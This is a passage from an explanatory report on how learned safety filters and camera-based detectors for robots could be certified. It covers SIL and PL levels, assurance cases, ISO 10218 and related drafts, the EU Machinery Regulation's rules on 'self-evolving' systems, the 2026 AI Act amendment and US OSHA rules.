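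Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced a SIL 1 certificate for NeuraSafe, a camera sensor that stops a machine, or keeps it from starting, when someone is in a critical zone. The Czech trade paper Technický týdeník names TÜV as the certifier. This certificate is closer to what a robot needs than the saw's classification is, because Invanta presents the sensor as a substitute for fences and scanners. Invanta said it was working towards higher levels. As of December 2026, no learned person detector appears to have reached SIL 2 or PL d, although companies do not publicise every certificate. No certified product seems to check a robot's proposed movements the way Safe-Guard does.

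### What an assurance case would have to contain

An assurance case is a written argument that connects a claim about safety to the evidence for it. Both TR 5469 and ISO/PAS 8800 rely on assurance cases where fixed requirements are lacking. The two documents, together with the weaknesses found in experiments, suggest what an assurance case for a filter on the workbench would need, although neither was written for action filters.

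| Part of the case | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|
| Claim | Which injuries the filter prevents, on which robot and with which policy |
| Operating conditions | The lighting, clothing, objects and human speeds for which the claim holds, and what happens outside them |
| Requirements | The highest acceptable miss rate for each type of hazard, and how it follows from an acceptable injury rate |
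| Data | Where the examples came from, how accurate the labels are, and which conditions are missing |
| Performance | Miss rates with confidence limits on the policy's own hazardous proposals, for each type of hazard |
| Hardware and code | Failure rates, self-tests and ordinary development records for everything except the weights |
| Response | A safe fallback from every state in which the filter may refuse, and enough time to carry it out |
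| Independence | Which faults could mislead both the policy and the filter, and why no command can bypass the check |
| Operation | How the maker will find missed hazards in service, and what it will retest after each change |
| Remaining doubts | The known gaps, and why the risk is acceptable despite them |

Engineers could complete the row on hardware and code with existing methods, but the row on performance is much harder. Safe-Guard's miss rate was 20.7 percent on the policy's own proposals, and the benchmark includes only seven cases of a knife reaching a hand. From these results, a maker could argue that Safe-Guard reduces collisions with the table, but not that it protects people from knives.

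The parts also depend on each other. Limiting the operating conditions to bare hands makes the performance tests easier, but somebody then has to make sure that nobody wears gloves. Retraining the policy also invalidates the performance evidence, so an assurance case for a filter is likely to cover one fixed pair of policy and filter. BGHM similarly certified HAND GUARD in combination with a specific model of saw.

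### Why some engineers expect such a case to fail

IFA refuses to classify HAND GUARD as a protective device because the maker would have to prove that the system recognises all hands in every work situation, which IFA considers impossible with machine learning. The same reasoning applies to every learned filter.

Like any safeguard, a light curtain can fail, but its maker can state that it detects every opaque object thicker than, for example, 14 millimetres. An inspector can check this by moving a rod of that thickness through the beams. Unlike the curtain, a camera-based safeguard has to recognise the object as a finger, and nobody can list all the ways a finger may look.

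Supporters of learned detectors rightly point out that the conventional safeguard also fails in practice. IFA reports that operators often leave the blade guard wrongly adjusted and that serious hand injuries keep happening as a result. A camera that missed one hand in a thousand might prevent more injuries than a badly adjusted guard. This supports adding the camera, which IFA allows, but not removing the guard.

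A more promising reply is to replace "all hands" with an agreed set of tests. Flame detectors already have such a set. The FL4000H is also approved under EN 54-10, a European standard whose tests use standard fires. DGUV (2026) has issued test principles, valid since February 2026, for cameras that distinguish people from objects. These principles define test objects and refer to a standard for pedestrian dummies. Similar tests for robot filters could include a gloved hand, a sleeve across the camera and a knife at several angles. Certifiers could then repeat the tests and compare results. However, developers would also train their networks on the published tests, so certifiers would need to keep some tests secret. Hands would also be harder than fires to cover with a set of tests, because people vary in more ways than burning fuel does.

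Kurzidem and colleagues are trying to make the method succeed, but their work also supports the sceptics. They write that it is impossible to derive definite safety requirements for a network's performance, and that test results are limited and open to interpretation, so developers have to add qualitative arguments. A functional-safety engineer may reasonably question whether such arguments can support a limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours. That limit requires three million hours of testing, and an argument about careful data collection does not reduce the amount needed.

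Nobody measures the failure rate of conventional software at SIL 3 either, and certifiers accept a disciplined development process instead. But engineers have decades of evidence about which practices prevent programming errors, and little about which ones prevent a network from missing a hand. IFA sees the table saw as a way to gain practical experience while the blade guard remains in place. Somebody would have to record when the camera missed a hand, as well as when it prevented an injury, for that experience to count in a later assurance case.

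## What robot standards and European machinery law require

ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 describe how to make a safety function reliable, but other standards determine which safety functions a robot needs. Robot standards are mostly voluntary, while machinery law is binding. From 20 January 2027, a new European regulation will require an outside assessment of some safety systems that use machine learning.

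### Safety functions in ISO 10218

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including the gripper, the workpiece and the space around the arm. ISO published new editions of both in 2025, and the American robot industry association, A3, adopted them as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 that same year.

By default, the 2011 editions required the controls that protect people to meet PL d, with a structure that no single fault could disable. The 2025 editions set requirements for individual safety functions and relax them for robots too small, slow and weak to do much harm. They also add cybersecurity requirements where an intrusion could affect safety. For an ordinary arm, PL d is still the usual level for functions such as the protective stop and the limits on speed and reach.

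A computed filter could perform some of these functions. Safety-rated controllers already enforce limits on joint position and speed using only the robot's own sensors. Another function in the standard slows or stops the arm as a person approaches, much as a control barrier function does. This function requires the person's position, which a laser scanner can supply at PL d but a camera with a trained network apparently cannot yet.

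Safe-Guard could not serve as any of these functions, because its maker would have to show that it meets the required level under ISO 13849-1 or the equivalent IEC standard. Neither standard has a method for verifying Safe-Guard's weights. A maker could still install it as an ordinary control function, as long as people remain protected when it fails. Part 2 also requires the integrator, the company that sets up the robot for its task, to assess the hazards of whatever the arm holds. If the arm holds a knife, the integrator has to reduce the risk from the knife by some means other than the filter.

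### The gap for balancing robots

No published ISO standard deals specifically with industrial robots that fall over without power. ISO 10218 covers manipulators and does not specify how a walking machine should stop. ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1 for legged or wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced. In June 2026, national standards bodies had begun to review a committee draft. It still had to pass an enquiry vote and usually a final vote, which together often take more than a year.

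The draft covers only workplaces that bar the public or restrict its access. It excludes robots whose speed and direction a person controls remotely, and loads such as molten metal or acid. A second part will cover applications, so the first part alone would not explain how to set up a humanoid beside a conveyor.

Two related drafts do not fill the gap. ISO says its draft on industrial mobile robots, ISO 26058-1, excludes machines with actively controlled stability. It also says ISO 25874, which contains requirements common to industrial and service robots, excludes robots already covered by ISO 10218 or ISO 13482. Both were still working drafts in June 2026, one stage behind ISO 25785-1.

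ISO 13482 is the closest standard for a humanoid in a home. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servants and machines that carry people, and ISO is revising it to cover service robots more broadly. Until this standards work is finished, a company selling a humanoid has to build much of its safety argument itself, as Ding and colleagues had to for the G1.

### Which filters need an outside assessment

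The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. It applies to most machines that companies sell or put into service in the EU. It exempts household appliances covered by the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment. It is unclear whether this exemption would include a humanoid that does housework.

The Regulation defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. A filter sold separately to perform a safety function is a safety component, even if it consists only of software. Annex I, Part A, lists products that manufacturers may not assess by themselves. Point 5 covers safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". Point 6 covers machines with such systems built in,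 if the systems have not been placed on the market separately.

For these products, the maker needs a notified body, which is a testing organisation that an EU country has authorised, to examine the design, approve and monitor the maker's quality system, or check each unit. By contrast, the maker of a light curtain can declare conformity without a notified body if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has listed as a way to meet the law.

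The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets* (2026) advises notified bodies to assess only the embedded learning system under point 6, not the whole machine. This keeps the work manageable but is a poor fit for runtime filters. Safe-Guard's miss rate was much higher on its own policy's proposals than on altered expert motion, so a notified body that tested the filter without the policy might see only the lower rate.

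A maker that does not rely on the filter to protect people could argue that the filter performs no safety function and therefore does not need assessment by a notified body. This argument is reasonable if conventional safeguards already reduce the risk enough, but it would be hard to defend if the maker also advertised the filter as a way to prevent injuries.

However, conventional safeguards may not meet every requirement. Under the Regulation, designers must pay particular attention to preventing a held object from falling, a kind of hazard that Safe-Guard handles better than a geometric check. If an objective can't be met with the current state of the art, the maker must come as close to it as possible. A learned filter might be the best way to do that, but relying on the filter would probably bring it under Part A.

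A filter also cannot simply replace physical guards. Where workers have to reach a tool, the Regulation requires fixed or interlocked guards around the parts of the tool not used in the work. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) records France's concern about a draft revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard for assessing machine risks. The draft would allow alternatives where such guards are impractical, and France considers this incompatible with the Regulation.

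The Regulation requires machines to be stable enough not to fall, and a power failure must not create a hazard. Strictly applied, these requirements would rule out using a walking humanoid near people unless it could sit down or brace itself on reserve power. The emergency-stop rules are more flexible, because a stop may trigger protective movements and must not create additional risks. Balancing does not in itself put a robot in Annex I, so its maker could declare conformity without a notified body. But if a trained network keeps the robot upright during a safety stop, point 6 of that annex may apply.

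### Frozen weights and "self-evolving" behaviour

Most learned filters, including Safe-Guard, stop learning after training and testing, so their weights are fixed in service. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether Part A covers these filters.

The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving behaviour" suggests that a frozen network does not have it, because the network always gives the same output for the same input. In its guidance on testing, DGUV distinguishes systems that have stopped learning, whose behaviour is fixed during development, from continuously learning systems, which keep changing in use. The Regulation also requires makers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour after its sale, and it mentions a "learning phase". Both phrases fit a machine that learns in the factory where it works. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026)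 describes the Regulation's idea of AI as self-evolving behaviour plus machine learning. If these are separate conditions, a frozen network clearly meets only the second.

Intertek (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that a network's behaviour evolved during training and that regulators are worried about the unpredictability of learned behaviour, regardless of when the learning took place. On this reading, even a reinforcement-learning model frozen after training falls under Part A. Intertek sells certification services, so it benefits from a broad reading, but its argument is somewhat persuasive. It points out that only a small share of AI systems in use keep learning, so Part A would cover very few systems under the narrow reading.

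The few products covered by the narrow reading, those that keep learning in operation, are also ones that safety specialists do not want. DGUV's guidance rules out any dangerous influence of continuously learning systems on safety functions, and TR 5469 allows learning in operation only where the AI cannot affect a safety function. It would be odd for lawmakers to require an outside assessment for these systems but not for the frozen networks that companies want to sell. Although the narrow reading fits the wording better, the broad one makes more sense of the list.

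The table shows how much depends on the choice.

| Filter | If frozen networks count as self-evolving | If only learning in service counts |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, and still learning in service | Notified body | Notified body |
| Learned, with frozen weights | Notified body | Maker's own assessment, unless another entry in Annex I applies |
| Computed, with a frozen network that locates people | Notified body for the network | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover the detector |
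| Computed from equations and conventional sensors | Maker's own assessment, unless another entry applies | The same |
| Learned, with no safety function | No assessment of the filter as a safety system | The same |

(The "other entries" are in Part B of Annex I, which lists devices that detect people and logic units for safety functions. These need a notified body only where the maker has not fully applied suitable harmonised standards.)

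The choice therefore matters most for a filter like Safe-Guard, which evaluates proposed movements and may not fit any entry in Part B. It matters less for a camera that uses a trained network to detect people, because no harmonised standard seems to cover such a camera.

The Commission is preparing an official guide to the Regulation, but agreement on AI safety functions has been difficult. In April, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) mentioned a "wide variety of positions" on them. The Commission's experts endorsed four other chapters on 5 November, while the AI chapter still lacked full approval, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The guide will not be binding. A cautious maker would go to a notified body now, since a certificate issued before January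 2027 can be used from the day the Regulation applies. The certificate lasts at most five years.

A factory that retrains a filter on its own near misses could also take on the manufacturer's legal duties, because the law treats anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine as its manufacturer. A change counts as substantial only if the original manufacturer did not plan it and it creates or increases a risk that requires new protective measures. Retraining might qualify if it makes the filter better at detecting gloves but worse at detecting bare hands.

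### Protection against corruption

The Regulation also addresses bypasses by requiring makers to identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them against accidental and deliberate corruption. For a learned filter, these would include its weights and its threshold. The machine must be able to show which safety software it is running, and it must record any intervention in that software or its settings, legitimate or not. Controls must also withstand attacks that the maker could reasonably foresee.

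The log of interventions and software versions must cover five years after each upload. Self-evolving systems must also keep data on their safety-related decisions for one year. A filter that checks one chunk a second makes 86,400 decisions a day, so the maker has to decide how much of each camera image to keep. If the maker keeps only risk scores, the record can show that the filter approved a movement but not whether a hand was visible.

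Self-evolving controls must also keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space". A computed filter can enforce the movement space, but the task is harder to define for a VLA because its main attraction is that it accepts instructions its maker didn't anticipate.

A harmonised standard, EN 50742, is meant to show makers how to meet the corruption rules. As of the April meeting, the European standards bodies aimed to publish it in October 2026, about three months before the rules apply. They were also checking about 670 existing standards against the Regulation, and the Commission said it would restrict those that do not cover new requirements such as AI safety. A maker that follows an older robot standard may therefore still not meet all of the law's requirements.

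### How machinery left the AI Act's high-risk regime

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements originally applied directly to AI safety components in machines, on top of machinery law, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed this. Parliament and the Council adopted the regulation on 8 July 2026, the Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it came into force on 27 July. Some accounts date the change to May, when negotiators reached the provisional deal described in IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*.

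The amendment moves the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act. The Act still determines which AI systems in machines are high-risk, but its detailed requirements no longer apply to them directly. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers from Parliament and the Council. Either institution can block a delegated act within two months, or four if it asks for an extension. The new rules must apply by 2 August 2028 and provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

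Until harmonised standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act. If a filter complies with them, authorities will presume that it meets the machinery requirements for high-risk AI.

Learned filters will therefore be subject to the Machinery Regulation for just over 18 months before the additional AI requirements have to apply. The move did not cause this gap, because the same amendment postponed the high-risk rules for AI in other products to the same date in August 2028, a year later than planned.

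The move affects who has duties. The amendment requires the Commission to carry over to machinery the AI Act's requirements for the systems themselves, and for quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. It does not require the Commission to carry over the article on the duties of companies that use high-risk AI, under which employers must tell workers and their representatives before introducing such a system. Other laws may still require employers to do this.

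### The dispute over double regulation

Manufacturers argue that two overlapping laws make a product more expensive without making it safer. In September 2025, four European associations of machine makers published *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions*. They feared that authorities would interpret the Machinery Regulation differently from the AI Act and the EU's new cybersecurity law. A company has to choose a robot's safety architecture years before selling it, and cannot do so sensibly while the meaning of "self-evolving" is unsettled. The associations asked for at least two more years for the AI rules, counted from the completion of the official guide. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, they dropped this request in early 2026 but still wanted the cybersecurity rules delayed to December 2027. They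 estimated that complying with the cybersecurity rules would cost more than €1 million for each platform architecture, excluding the cost of the AI rules.

Trade unions argue that delaying and simplifying the rules would leave workers less protected. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver gets no warning, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Ståhl and Romani argue that voluntary standards cannot create protection that the law does not guarantee, and that narrowing the definition of "safety component" any further could exclude such brakes from the high-risk rules. They think responsibility should stay with the companies that design, make and deploy the system. The European Trade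 Union Confederation (ETUC) had already opposed the postponement. It doubted that unprepared companies would use the extra time, and warned that buyers would be unable to tell compliant products from non-compliant ones.

Both sides have a point. One recital of the amendment states that the two laws might overlap, while another states that the AI Act complements product laws without duplicating them. A single set of requirements would help makers of learned filters if the Commission writes it in time. According to the April minutes, no delay to the cybersecurity rules was expected, so the manufacturers did not get everything they wanted.

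The forklift example is partly out of date, because the Machinery Regulation will require the maker to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year if the braking system counts as self-evolving. But this data is kept only to prove conformity when an authority asks, and the driver and the safety representative gain no right to see it. Emergency braking clearly remains a safety component under the amended definition, which covers parts intended to prevent risks to people and parts whose failure endangers them. The unions' concern is stronger for systems that a maker presents as driver assistance, because under the recitals user assistance alone is not a safety function.

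### The United States

American law puts the main duty on employers rather than robot makers. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA, which enforces the act, has general rules on guarding machines but no standard specifically for robots. R15.06 is voluntary, though inspectors can use such a standard as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard. A company can therefore sell a robot with a learned filter without the kind of outside assessment that Europe's notified bodies carry out, and the authorities might not examine the filter until after an accident or a complaint.

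OSHA's 1988 rule for mechanical power presses lets a light curtain start the press as soon as the operator's hands are clear, but only if an organisation recognised by OSHA has validated the system. In a review published in 2004, OSHA found that no organisation had applied for recognition, so employers could not use the method. Europe's requirement for outside approval could similarly keep learned filters off the market if too few notified bodies are able and willing to assess trained networks.
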